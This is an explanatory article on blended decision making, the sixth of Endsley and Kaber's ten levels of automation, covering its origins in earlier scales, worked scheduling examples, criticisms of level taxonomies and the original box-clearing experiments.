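# Blended decision making: when a computer chooses the processing order and an operator can approve or override it

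## What is blended decision making?

In blended decision making, a computer selects one course of action and carries it out if a human operator approves. The operator may also reject the selection and enter another, which the computer then carries out. The term comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and names the sixth of ten levels of automation in a taxonomy by Mica Endsley and David Kaber. Each level is a stated division of a task's functions between human and computer. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes the taxonomy in full.

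Endsley and Kaber used a computer simulation to study work in which tasks arrive faster than anyone can finish them. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes the simulation. Boxes of different colours and sizes move at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. The operator earns a reward for every box eliminated in time and incurs a penalty for every box that reaches the deadline. A half-eliminated box earns nothing, and there are always more boxes on the screen than the operator can clear. The operator therefore needs a processing order, which is the sequence for handling the waiting tasks, and has to accept losing some of them.

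An invented example shows how much the order can matter. Box A takes 4 seconds to eliminate, expires after 5 and is worth 10 points. Box B takes 3 seconds, expires after 6 and is worth 20 points. Box C takes 5 seconds, expires after 10 and is worth 15 points. An operator who always works on the box nearest its deadline finishes A at second 4, starts on B, loses it at second 6 with one second of work left, and then has only 4 seconds for C, which needs 5. Ignoring penalties, that earns 10 points. No order eliminates all three boxes in time, but taking B and then C finishes them at seconds 3 and 8 and earns 35 points.

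Under blended decision making, the computer works out the sequence B, C and displays it. If the operator accepts it, the computer starts on B. But the operator may know something the points don't reflect, for example that A stands for an aircraft short of fuel. The operator can then enter A, C, which earns only 25 points, and the computer carries out that sequence.

### The four functions and the ten levels

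Endsley and Kaber divide control of a task like this into four functions. Monitoring is scanning the displays to check the system's state. Generating is coming up with options, or strategies, for reaching the goals. Selecting is choosing one, and implementing is carrying it out. In the example, monitoring is watching the boxes and their speeds, generating is coming up with sequences such as "A, C" and "B, C", selecting is choosing one of them, and implementing is eliminating the boxes one after another.

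Each function can be assigned to the human, the computer or both. With four functions, that allows 81 combinations, and the taxonomy keeps ten of them. According to Kaber and Endsley, the choice depended on what humans and computers can each sense and process in four kinds of work: advanced manufacturing, the remote control of machines, air traffic control and piloting. In all four, an operator pursues several goals at once and has to divide attention among many tasks in little time. The ten levels assign the functions as follows.

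| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
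| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Level 6 is the only row in the table in which human and computer share the selecting, which Kaber and Endsley call "joint human-computer selection of processing plans". The human and computer have unequal roles, because the computer draws up options and selects one before the operator responds. The operator can approve that selection, pick another option from the computer's list, or enter a new one. The computer always implements the chosen option. In the neighbouring rows, the human alone selects at level 5 (decision support) and the computer alone selects at level 8 (automated decision making).

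At level 6, blended decision making lets the operator either veto the computer's choice, which stops it, or override it, which replaces it with another. An operator who could only veto could keep a bad sequence from starting, but would still have no sequence to work with while the boxes continued towards the deadline.

It is safer to read each row as a separate design than to treat the level numbers as amounts of automation, because a higher level does not always take more from the human. At level 7, the computer alone generates the options, but selection goes back entirely to the human, who must choose from the computer's list. Whether an operator has more say at level 7 than at level 6 depends on which matters more in the job, making the choice or being free to think of an option the computer missed.

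Not all the levels of automation correspond to familiar equipment, and blended decision making had no counterpart in a study of airline cockpits. For that study, *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* (Kaber, 2000) matched five other levels to ways of flying the MD-11, a three-engined airliner. The modes that control speed, heading and altitude resembled batch processing, in which the pilot decides on a value and the machine carries it out. Programming a flight plan into the aircraft's computer resembled decision support. Fully automated flight with the pilot able to step in and reprogram the route resembled supervisory control. The other two levels were shared control and full automation.

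### Where the level came from

The idea that a computer might act only once a person agrees is older than the taxonomy. Its best-known early statement is in a report on robot submarines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. A teleoperator is a machine of this kind, with sensors and moving parts that extend a person's reach into a place too remote or dangerous to enter. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank expected computers to take over some of the control, but not all of it, and they described the possible divisions of labour in ten steps. In paraphrase:

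1. The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it.
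7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human what it did only if the human asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the human what it did only if it decides that the human should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does the job, whether to tell the human.

Blended decision making derives directly from step 5 of the scale. The first six steps are mainly about who decides and who acts, while the last four are mostly about how much the computer reports afterwards. That made sense for a vehicle on the seabed, where the operator depends on what the machine sends back. The scale is less useful to a designer deciding which parts of a task to automate, because it does not separate the job of drawing up options from the job of choosing among them.

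Endsley proposed a shorter scheme in 1987, in work on expert systems for advanced aircraft cockpits. (An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to recommend or make decisions.) Its levels differ in who suggests, decides and acts, and in whether the human must concur or can veto. At one end, the human decides and acts without help. With decision support, the system suggests, and the human still decides and acts. At the "consensual" level, the system decides and acts if the human concurs. At the "monitored" level, the system decides and acts unless the human vetoes. Under full automation, the system decides and acts with no human involvement.

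The consensual and monitored levels correspond to steps 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At the consensual level, the computer waits until the operator approves, while at the monitored level it goes ahead unless the operator objects. Human factors researchers also call these management by consent and management by exception, respectively. Blended decision making is a form of management by consent.

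The later taxonomy mainly added a finer division of decision making. Step 5 and the consensual level both describe what happens when the human agrees, but their wording alone does not settle what happens when the human refuses. Endsley and Kaber separated generating options from selecting one and let the human take part in both, so an operator who refuses the computer's choice can supply the option that the computer will carry out. They also intended their levels to apply to a wide range of mental and physical tasks, whereas the 1978 scale had grown out of one technology.

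Researchers in other fields have since used the taxonomy. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, a paper on workplace safety, uses the ten-level model as a guide to who should be in charge of what when people work with automated systems. In one of the arrangements it describes as favourable, human and machine share monitoring, planning and option selection, and the human makes the final decision. This arrangement is close to level 6, but the paper's support for it does not settle whether the experiments favour that level in particular.

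### Why researchers wanted intermediate levels

Kaber observed in his doctoral dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, that research had long treated automation mostly as all or nothing, with each task given to either the human or the computer. Kaber and Endsley describe how designers in industry tried to cut costs by giving the computer every task it was technically able to do, hoping to reduce the operators' work and therefore the number of operators. The tasks left to people often did not add up to a coherent job, and it was difficult to train anyone to do them.

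The result is the out-of-the-loop problem. People who take over a task from automation control it more slowly or less well than if they had been running it themselves. Kaber and Endsley trace this to several causes that tend to occur together. People pay less attention when they have nothing to do but watch. They come to trust a reliable machine too much and stop checking it, and they lose track of the system's state. Over a longer period, they also lose the manual skills they would need to take over. These problems may go unnoticed until the automation fails, which is when the operator is most needed.

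One of their examples is the crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 on take-off from Detroit in 1987, which killed all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. They relied on an automatic warning and had not checked for themselves, but the warning did not sound. The case shows how a person can lose track of one part of a system because a machine normally monitors it. It is not a pure instance of the problem, since the pilots were flying the aircraft and had delegated only a check.

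Intermediate levels were meant to keep the operator involved without giving up the computer's help. An operator who still generates or selects options has a reason to look at the displays and understand them, and should be better prepared if the computer stops. Kaber and Endsley also expected that human judgement could catch poor decisions by the computer, and that the computer's capacity to process data could improve on what people manage alone.

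Kaber and Endsley list three roles to which humans are badly suited: supervising a computer, monitoring for rare events, and passive information processing, in which the operator observes what another controller does and agrees or disagrees with it. An operator at level 6 who repeatedly reads and approves the computer's choice is doing something very similar to the third. Such an operator nominally shares three of the four functions, but can skip generating and selecting options because pressing "accept" is enough to keep the work moving. Level 6 may therefore keep a person in the loop or reproduce the problem it was supposed to solve, probably depending on how the operator uses it. Which of these happens cannot be determined from the table, only by measuring what operators know, how hard they work and how well they perform.

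### Measuring awareness and workload

Situation awareness is what operators know about the system. Endsley's account, now the standard one, has three levels. At level 1, perception, the operator notices that a box is on the screen and how fast it is moving. At level 2, comprehension, the operator understands that the box is valuable and that its deadline is close. At level 3, projection, the operator foresees that the box will expire before the current task is finished. Each level builds on the one before it, and an override needs all three because, to improve on the computer's order, an operator has to foresee where that order will lead.

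The usual way to measure situation awareness in a simulator is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Kaber describes a version for airline pilots. The simulation freezes mid-flight and hides the cockpit displays. The pilot then answers questions about that moment, such as what the heading, altitude or airspeed was. The software had about 45 questions, of which 20 concerned perception, 16 comprehension and 9 projection. The displays then return and the flight resumes. Researchers score the pilot by the percentage of answers that match the recorded state of the aircraft.

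This method is attractive because it does not rely on people's opinions of their own awareness, which may be badly wrong. But it tests what an operator can remember while the screen is blank, so someone who could have found a number in a second gets no credit for knowing exactly where to look.

Workload is the demand that a task places on the operator, and researchers usually measure it by asking. The most common instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a trial the operator rates six aspects of the task from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well he or she thinks the task went (with failure at the high end). The operator also goes through the six aspects in pairs, of which there are 15, and says for each pair which one contributed more to the workload. The number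 of times an aspect wins, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. The overall score is then a weighted average:

workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15

If time pressure has a rating of 80 and is chosen in all five of its comparisons, it contributes 80 × 5 ÷ 15, or about 27 points, to the total. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings.

Since the ratings come from the operator, they record how demanding the work felt. In a job with more tasks than anyone can finish, a low score may mean that the computer has taken over work that left the operator too little time to think. It may equally mean that the operator has stopped checking the computer's choices, and the score alone doesn't show which.

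## How does it differ from decision support?

In Kaber and Endsley's table, decision support (level 5), blended decision making (level 6) and automated decision making (level 8) differ only in who selects the option. Comparing them therefore isolates the effect of shifting that choice from human to computer.

### One decision at three levels

Suppose four tasks are waiting. Only one can be done at a time, and finishing exactly at the deadline counts.

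| Task | Minutes needed | Due at minute | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 3 |

Tasks A, B and C take 9 minutes in total and are all due by minute 7, so one of them must be dropped. On these figures, the best order is B-C-D, which finishes its tasks at minutes 3, 7 and 8 and earns 35 points. The second-best order, A-C-D, earns 33.

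The operator, however, knows that C will take 5 minutes. B-C-D would then finish C at minute 8, one minute late, and earn only the 15 points for B and D. A-C-D would finish C on time, at minute 7, and still earn 33. Errors like the computer's are common in planning software. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, calls optimisation algorithms brittle because they can take into account only the variables that their designers could quantify and judged critical. A route planner, for example, may have no information about an accident ahead.

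Assume that the operator has a moment to respond before minute 0, when work has to start.

With decision support, the computer shows a ranked list of processing orders, starting with B-C-D at 35 points and A-C-D at 33, and the operator can add others. Nothing starts until the operator selects an order. Selecting A-C-D takes a single press, the same as B-C-D, though it means going against the ranking.

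With blended decision making, the computer has already selected B-C-D and prompts the operator to approve it. As with decision support, nothing starts until the operator responds. The operator can approve the selection with one press. To choose A-C-D instead, the operator first needs a reason to consider other orders, and then has to reject the selection and find A-C-D in the list or enter it.

With automated decision making, the computer starts B-C-D at minute 0 without waiting for anyone. An operator who disagrees can suggest A-C-D, since the human still helps draw up options at this level. But the computer still selects B-C-D, because it scores that order at 35 points and A-C-D at 33.

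| | Decision support (5) | Blended decision making (6) | Automated decision making (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening move | Computer lists orders | Computer selects B-C-D and asks | Computer selects B-C-D and starts |
| Operator does nothing | No task starts | No task starts | B-C-D runs: 15 points |
| Operator agrees | Selects B-C-D: 15 points | Approves B-C-D: 15 points | No action needed: 15 points |
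| Operator prefers A-C-D | Selects it: 33 points | Replaces B-C-D with it: 33 points | Can only suggest it: 15 points |

Levels 5 and 6 have identical results in every row. An operator who acts on what he or she knows about C earns 33 points at either level, and one who goes along with the computer earns 15. So any difference in performance between the two levels in practice must come from how often operators use their knowledge or how long they take. At level 8, by contrast, even a fully alert operator may be unable to help.

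The deadlines keep approaching while the operator thinks. A-C-D works only if it starts at minute 0. If the operator responds after that but by minute 2, it is too late for A, and the best remaining order is C-D, for 23 points. Between minutes 2 and 3, it is also too late for C, which leaves B-D, for 15 points. After minute 3, only D is left, for 3 points. An operator who spends more than three minutes improving on the computer's choice scores lower than one who accepts that bad choice at once.

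Letting the operator correct the computer's data would also solve the problem, without changing who selects. If the operator could tell the computer that C takes 5 minutes, the computer would recalculate and select A-C-D by itself, even at level 8. The ten-level table doesn't specify whether an operator can correct the data, but in this example that design decision matters as much as who selects.

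### When the operator must choose from the computer's list

At level 7, the rigid system, nothing happens until the operator picks from the computer's list, and the list doesn't need a default. If the list consists of B-C-D and A-C-D, the operator picks A-C-D and earns 33 points, just as at level 5.

Level 7 works poorly when the best order is missing from the list. If C had needed 6 minutes, the operator would have wanted A-B-D, which earns 25 points. Of the two listed orders, B-C-D would earn 15 points and A-C-D 13. The operator would have to pick one even if he or she could see that both were poor. At level 6, the same operator could enter A-B-D if he or she thought of it in time. A longer list would reduce the problem at level 7 but take longer to read, and with tight deadlines the delay also loses points.

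### Approving, vetoing and substituting

Descriptions of automated systems often fail to distinguish between the power to approve the computer's choice before the computer acts on it, the power to veto it, and the power to replace it with another, which is overriding in the strict sense. A designer can grant any of these without the others, and the example shows how useful each one is.

An operator who can only approve or refuse will refuse B-C-D. That avoids the 15-point result but earns no points until the computer proposes another order. One refusal is enough if the computer proposes A-C-D before minute 0, but if it takes a minute to recalculate, A will have expired.

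Now suppose the computer starts B unless somebody stops it, and the operator stops it at minute 1. If the operator can only veto, nothing is left running. If the operator can also substitute, they can enter C-D and earn 23 points, which is better than 15 but 10 fewer than they could have earned by using the same knowledge a minute earlier.

In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) treats the person as a supervisor and the automation as a subordinate, and distinguishes levels of authority that the supervisor can delegate. Under "recommend" authority, the subordinate proposes courses of action, and the supervisor decides which to take and who will carry it out. Under "approval" authority, the subordinate submits one or more plans and may carry one out once the supervisor approves it. Under "override" authority, the subordinate goes ahead, and the supervisor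 may step in and change any part of the plan. Miller warns that stepping in may come too late or make the system unstable.

Blended decision making does not exactly match any of Miller's grades. The computer waits for approval, as under approval authority, but the operator can also enter a different plan. Miller's definition of approval does not include this, although a supervisor can set limits on the plan in advance. Decision support (level 5) is close to recommend authority, except that the computer always carries out the plan.

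A time limit can turn decision support into a system that acts unless the operator stops it. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) presents an eight-level scheme for teams of people and machines and tries it out on a fleet of uncrewed boats. At the "task delegation" level, the human selects one of the tasks that the automation proposes, which sounds like decision support. But if the human selects nothing within a preset time, the automation carries out its own proposal. An operator who is busy when the timer runs out gets B-C-D, exactly as at level 8. One of the paper's designs for safety-critical actions is called "human-approved execution", but it also lets the system act when a visible countdown expires. The operator has a veto with a deadline, and calling this approval obscures the fact that the system can act without anyone approving. Experiments have compared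 systems that wait for consent with systems that act unless stopped, and their results bear on how much this difference matters.

### Does a proposed default leave the choice with the human?

The operator has as much authority at level 6 as at level 5, because every order available at level 5 is also available at level 6, and nothing starts at either level without the operator's action. However, the operator may not use that authority to choose. Neelam Naikar has drawn a similar distinction in criticising level scales. As summarised in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019), the argument is that such scales describe who does what in a system, but designers also need to work out who can do what. The table's entry for selecting at level 6 is "both", which correctly describes who can select, but the computer may have made every selection in a given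 hour of work.

In the extreme case, which Ben Wagner calls "quasi-automation" in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, the decision process is completely automated except for a human who acts as a rubber stamp. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU authority, similarly warns that adding a human to the process of making automated decisions that affect people's rights does not in itself ensure better outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

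Level 6 makes it easy to approve the computer's choice without checking it. To reject B-C-D for a good reason, the operator has to connect a fact about C with the schedule, see that C has no spare time, and think of A-C-D before work starts. Accepting B-C-D requires none of this. The computer's choice therefore goes ahead whenever the operator is tired, rushed or unsure, even though the operator still has the right to choose.

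But a default may save the operator's attention. An operator who faces dozens of such decisions an hour may have useful private knowledge about only a few of them. Decision support makes that operator select every time, even with nothing to add, and this may use up the attention that the few important cases need. A list also doesn't guarantee real choice. An operator at level 5 who always takes the top line with one press is rubber-stamping too, and if the screen highlights that line, the two levels become hard to tell apart.

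A practical test would be to change the computer's default and see whether the final decision changes too. An operator who would approve either B-C-D or A-C-D, whichever the computer proposed, has left the choice to the computer, while one who ends up with A-C-D either way has made the choice. By this test, who decides could vary between operators of the same level 6 system, or between the morning and the end of a shift for the same operator.

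The design of the display can affect whether an operator notices a bad proposal. If the screen shows only "B-C-D, 35 points", the operator has no hint that the decision was close. If it also shows A-C-D at 33 points, and that C would finish with no time to spare, an operator who has doubts about C can see that they matter. Whether operators use this information, and how often they notice a bad proposal at all, are empirical questions.

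### Can one number describe a division of work?

In the example, the result depends partly on whether the operator can correct the computer's data, how many options the computer shows, how the screen presents them, and what happens when time runs out. A level number does not specify any of these. Critics of level scales argue that no single number could describe how people and machines share work.

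One version of the argument is that a level combines several dimensions into one. Miller proposed three. The first is authority, or how far the automation may act without asking. The second is how abstract a task it can take on. A travel assistant who can act on "Get me to LAX on Monday" has more autonomy than one who must be told which website to use and whether to book a car. The third is the resources it controls, since being free to make $5,000 decisions is different from having to ask about anything over $100. A computer that needs approval for the order of four small tasks and one that needs approval for a hospital's surgery schedule could both be at level 6.

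Authority can also vary within one job. In Miller's example of sending a drone to photograph a target, the automation might need approval to launch the drone, have full authority over the flight to the target, and only make recommendations about taking the picture. No single level of automation describes the whole mission.

Others have reached similar conclusions. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues disputed common misconceptions about autonomous systems. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review of research on robots that share control with people, counts Bradshaw among the researchers who see that relationship as multidimensional. In medicine, *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of clinical robots, recommends describing autonomy on four dimensions because a single label can hide important differences in human oversight. The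 dimensions are what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without continuous human input, and who sets goals, approves, overrides and remains accountable.

A second objection is to dividing the work at all. Cummings notes that critics fault the scales for focusing on exclusive roles and paying too little attention to how human and computer might collaborate. Matthew Johnson, one of Bradshaw's co-authors, and his colleagues have proposed co-active design. As Kaber describes it, designers study how human and machine depend on each other and use the result to decide what to automate. A designer who applied this method to the four tasks would probably notice quickly that the computer depends on the operator for the true length of C, but might never notice it by starting with the question of who should select.

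In 2018, David Kaber, co-author of the ten-level taxonomy, reopened the dispute in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms that Kaber's article acknowledged: that some levels should not be used, that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes, and that they address the wrong design question. Kaber still wanted to keep the scales and improve them by adding detail about each level's expected effects on performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

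The harshest reply came from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear power plants and other complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they doubted that more detail would help, because the existing scales had failed to predict how professionals perform. Only four of the 18 studies in a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues had used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators to these four. For each study, they reported the rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance on the main task in routine conditions. This number runs from −1, when performance always falls as automation increases, to 1, when it always rises. The five results were −0.816, 0, 0, 0 and 1.

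That is a poor record for a theory meant to guide design, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The method ranked two conditions as different only if the difference was statistically significant, so a study with too few participants to detect an effect would count as a zero. The five studies also covered very different jobs and kinds of automation. The results are a good reason not to trust a general prediction about level 6 in a control room, but they can't show that who selects makes no difference there.

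Jamieson and Skraaning also cite practitioners who tried level scales and gave them up. Several airlines had policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy. They dropped the rigid definitions after finding that pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that have no natural order. In oil drilling, a technical group reviewed Endsley and Kaber's levels and Sheridan and Verplank's over five or six meetings. Nobody at a 2014 industry workshop said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the idea useful.

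### Separate scales for separate roles

The human–automation collaboration taxonomy (HACT) is an alternative that uses three scales instead of one. It grew out of work on planning tasks such as rerouting aircraft around bad weather, and it divides decision making into three roles. The moderator keeps the process moving and makes sure each step happens. The generator analyses the data and produces workable solutions. The decider makes the final selection and has veto power. Each role has a score from 2, when the human does it alone, to −2, when the computer does, and 0 means that they share it equally. For example, a system scores (2, 0, 2) if the human sets the pace, human and computer search for solutions together, and the human decides.

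Two of the roles, moderating and generating, cover things that the ten levels leave out. If a countdown starts the computer's choice when the operator doesn't respond, the computer is a moderator, even if the operator nominally decides. The operator has a larger part in generating if they can correct the length of C, or rule out certain orders before the search begins.

HACT is less helpful for distinguishing levels 5 and 6. It gives the decider role a score of 2 if only the human can validate a solution and the computer cannot veto it. That describes level 5 and arguably level 6, where nothing starts without the operator's approval. Picking from a list and accepting a default would then get the same score, although they may require very different amounts of thought.

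In one experiment, 20 US Navy personnel used three interfaces to match missiles to missions. The human moderated and decided in all three, so only the generator score changed. It was 1 for a mostly manual interface, 0 for one in which the operator could steer the computer's search or work by hand, and −1 for one in which the computer did most of the searching. Participants did worst with the computer-led interface, and their performance did not differ significantly between the other two. A scale that records only who makes the final decision would rate all three the same and miss this difference. However, the experiment did not isolate the cause, because the computer-led interface was also entirely graphical, while the other two showed the raw data. The lack of raw data may have hurt performance more than the operators' smaller role in searching. HACT's developers also accept that it describes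 systems and that designers cannot yet use it to predict which combination of scores will work best.

### What levels are still good for

Endsley answered Kaber's article by defending levels of automation. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* describes the reply as a review of their benefits. According to Kaber's summary, Endsley agreed that designers need a model covering a broader range of factors, but kept the level of automation as one variable within it. Endsley had published such a model the year before in *From Here to Autonomy*, which puts levels alongside two other ways of arranging the interaction: adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes over time, and granularity of control, which is how detailed the operator's instructions have to be. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018), a set of slides from the following spring, treats the level as how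 much to automate, which designers decide along with what to automate and when.

On this view, a level is no longer supposed to sum up a whole system, which is much of what the critics argued about description. The remaining claim is that it matters who does what in a given task, and that designers have to decide this. In 2014 Cummings acknowledged that levels, though imperfect, had given engineers a way to picture the possible designs and a language for arguing about them. By 2018, in Kaber's summary, Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems.

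Levels make controlled experiments easier, an advantage that critics tend to overlook. Decision support, blended decision making and automated decision making differ only in who selects, so an experimenter can vary that while keeping the task, the display and the computer's algorithm the same. Three separate scales, or a full analysis of how human and machine depend on each other, would describe a real control room better but would make such a comparison harder to set up. The result of such an experiment, however, holds only for one task with one kind of display, and applying it to an aircraft or a power plant takes further evidence.

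Designers have begun to set the level of automation separately for different parts of a job. van Tuijn and colleagues asked two naval experts to compare an interface in which the human selects from proposed tasks with one in which the automation acts on goals and the human can step in afterwards. Neither interface was a clear favourite with any expert group or in any scenario, so the designers built a mixed version. Its automation gathers and interprets information largely by itself, ranks possible actions for the human to accept or overrule, and handles routine manoeuvres without asking. Two further experts supported varying the level from step to step. Four people's opinions of a prototype are weak evidence that the mixed version works better, but they show why a single level for the whole job was hard to justify.

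## What did the original experiments find?

Endsley and Kaber tested all ten levels with their box-clearing simulation. The number of boxes people handled did not differ significantly between blended decision making, decision support, where the human selects the processing order, and automated decision making, where the computer does. How well people understood the task did differ, but the differences went against the idea that operators stay better informed when they do more of the work.

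### The original game

Kaber and Endsley adapted their simulation from one that Kamil Tulga and Thomas Sheridan had developed at MIT. In *Dynamic Decisions and Work Load in Multitask Supervisory Control*, Tulga and Sheridan (1980) studied how a person shares out a single resource among tasks that appear at random, last for different periods and carry different rewards. Their earlier paper, *A Model for Dynamic Allocation of Human Attention Among Multiple Tasks*, describes the basic game, which they designed with airline pilots in mind. Blocks drift across a screen towards a deadline. The player works on a block by holding a cursor level with it, which gradually makes the block narrower. Taller blocks earn more per second of work. A block that touches the deadline disappears, and the player can earn nothing more from it.

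In the standard version, each of three streams delivered a new block every 20 seconds on average, and each block took 5 seconds to clear. A new block therefore appeared about every 6.7 seconds, so players had enough time to clear them all on average, but not when several arrived together. The three players earned between 91% and 94% of the available value. Their average fell only from 93% to 89% when the blocks moved two and a half times as fast, but it fell to 65% when the players could work only half as fast. Because losing working time lowers the score so much, a computer's advice helps only if it gains players more value than they lose while reading it.

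Sheridan and Tulga also wrote a program to play the game. It calculated the best order for all the blocks in view, started on the first and recalculated whenever a new block appeared. If all the blocks were present from the start, the program did best when it gave full weight to later earnings. If new blocks kept arriving, it sometimes did slightly better when it gave later earnings a little less weight.

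The best order for the boxes already present can turn out worse than another order when a new box arrives, as an invented example shows. Box U takes 3 seconds, expires at second 3 and is worth 2 points. Box V takes 5 seconds, expires at second 10 and is worth 20. A box finished exactly at its deadline counts. The best order for these two is U-V, for 22 points. But at second 1 a new box, W, appears, with the same length, deadline and value as V. Even if the player abandons U immediately, there isn't time for both V and W, so the best possible total is still 22. A player who had started with V could have finished it at second 5 and W at second 10, for 40 points.

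Sheridan and Tulga concluded that people with a lot to do, little time and new tasks constantly arriving should not plan too far ahead, and should mostly do the most important task first. At level 6, an operator who approved U-V would be approving the best order for the boxes on the screen. The operator could improve on that order only by anticipating something not yet on the screen.

### How Endsley and Kaber ran their test

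In the version Kaber and Endsley used, players had to limit collisions as well as expired boxes. Thirty university students each completed four 10-minute trials.

Two of the four trials tested what happened when the automation failed. In each of these, the automation stopped at three random moments and the student had to work manually for one minute each time, which left seven minutes of normal operation. In the other two trials, the simulation froze at three random moments for the SAGAT questions on situation awareness.

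Kaber and Endsley's 1997 summary leaves out how they assigned students to levels. Thirty students each completed two failure trials and two awareness trials, for a total of 60 of each kind. If each trial used one level and the researchers spread the trials evenly, every level had six trials of each kind, and as few as three students may have supplied all the data for a level.

The summary also identifies blended decision making only by its row in the table of ten levels. It doesn't describe the approval prompt, the number of orders on the computer's list or the steps needed to replace the computer's choice. These details affect how easy it is to approve an order without reading it. The rate at which students rejected the computer's order would also have been useful, because if they almost never did, level 6 worked in practice much like level 8.

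### Boxes handled and boxes missed

The main results for normal operation were as follows.

| Measure | Better results | Poorer results | Blended decision making (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes handled | Levels 2 and 3 | Level 1; levels 4, 5, 6 and 8 also fell below 2 and 3 | No significant difference from 5 or 8 |
| Boxes expired | Fewest at levels 7 and 8 | Most at level 1 | Not among the lowest |
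| Comprehension | Levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 | Levels 1 to 5 and 7 | In the better group |
| Perception and projection | No significant differences | No significant differences | No significant difference |

The summary reports which differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but it does not give the averages. The table therefore shows which levels did better but not by how much.

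The computer helped most by carrying out the work. Students handled far more boxes than under manual control both at level 2 (action support), where human and computer carry out the work together, and at level 3 (batch processing), where the computer does it alone. At both levels, the student still devised and selected the processing order.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that performance was significantly worse when the human and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Levels 3, 5 and 7 allow this comparison because they differ only in who generates the options. The human does so at level 3, both do at level 5, and the computer does at level 7. At all three levels, the human selects an option and the computer implements it.

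Kaber and Endsley suggested that having to generate options may have overloaded the students, but this cannot fully explain the result, because students at levels 2 and 3 generated all the options themselves and did better. The added difficulty may have come from having two sources of options. A student who has thought of one order and then sees several others has to read and compare them while the boxes keep moving. In blended decision making, the operator and the computer also both generate options, so this difficulty would arise even if sharing the selection caused none.

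Two comparisons isolate the effect of selection, one between levels 5, 6 and 8, and the other between level 7, where the human selects, and level 9, where the computer does. Neither showed a significant difference in the number of boxes handled.

Students handled the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, but the fewest boxes expired at level 7 (rigid system) and level 8 (automated decision making). Kaber and Endsley noted that these two levels divide the generating of options differently, apparently without much effect on the result. The two measures may differ because a computer's order keeps boxes close to their deadline from expiring, while a person working freely gets through more boxes but leaves some urgent ones too late. The counts alone are not enough to confirm this.

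Neither count shows whether people chose well. In the first example in this report, the orders B-C and A-C each eliminated two boxes, but B-C earned 35 points and A-C earned 25. Similarly, at some settings Sheridan and Tulga's program completed more tasks than the human players without earning more, because it spent time on unimportant blocks. Selecting an order mostly means deciding which boxes to give up, so an experiment that only counted boxes could miss a real improvement in those decisions.

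### Less choosing, better understanding

Students at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 understood the situation better than students at the other levels. They knew more about which tasks had priority and how far each had progressed. The computer selects the processing order at all four of these levels, but at level 6, blended decision making, the student can approve or override its selection.

Manual control was in the group with poorer understanding, and full automation was in the group with better understanding. This is hard to reconcile with the theory behind intermediate levels of automation, which holds that people lose track of a system when a machine runs it for them. If so, understanding should have been best under manual control and worst under full automation.

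Kaber and Endsley attributed the result to task load. Students who had to select an order, on top of monitoring the screen and thinking up options, had less time to look at the boxes. They had more time when the computer did some or all of the selecting. *Level of automation effects* reports both lower workload and better awareness when the computer did the selecting, which fits this explanation.

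But the explanation fits some levels better than others. At level 7 the computer generates all the options and the student only picks one. At level 6 the student nominally shares in both generating and selecting. If workload grew with the number of jobs, level 7 should have left more time for looking at the screen, but understanding was better at level 6. The explanation could still hold if picking from a list takes a lot of attention and approving a default takes very little. In that case, the students at level 6 understood more because they did less choosing than the level allows.

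The result may also not hold outside the laboratory. A student at level 10 had a game to watch for ten minutes and, at least after the first freeze, knew that questions were coming. An operator on a night shift has neither reason to pay attention. Ten-minute trials are too short to test prolonged monitoring, and students who had been through the failure trials had good reason not to trust the computer too much.

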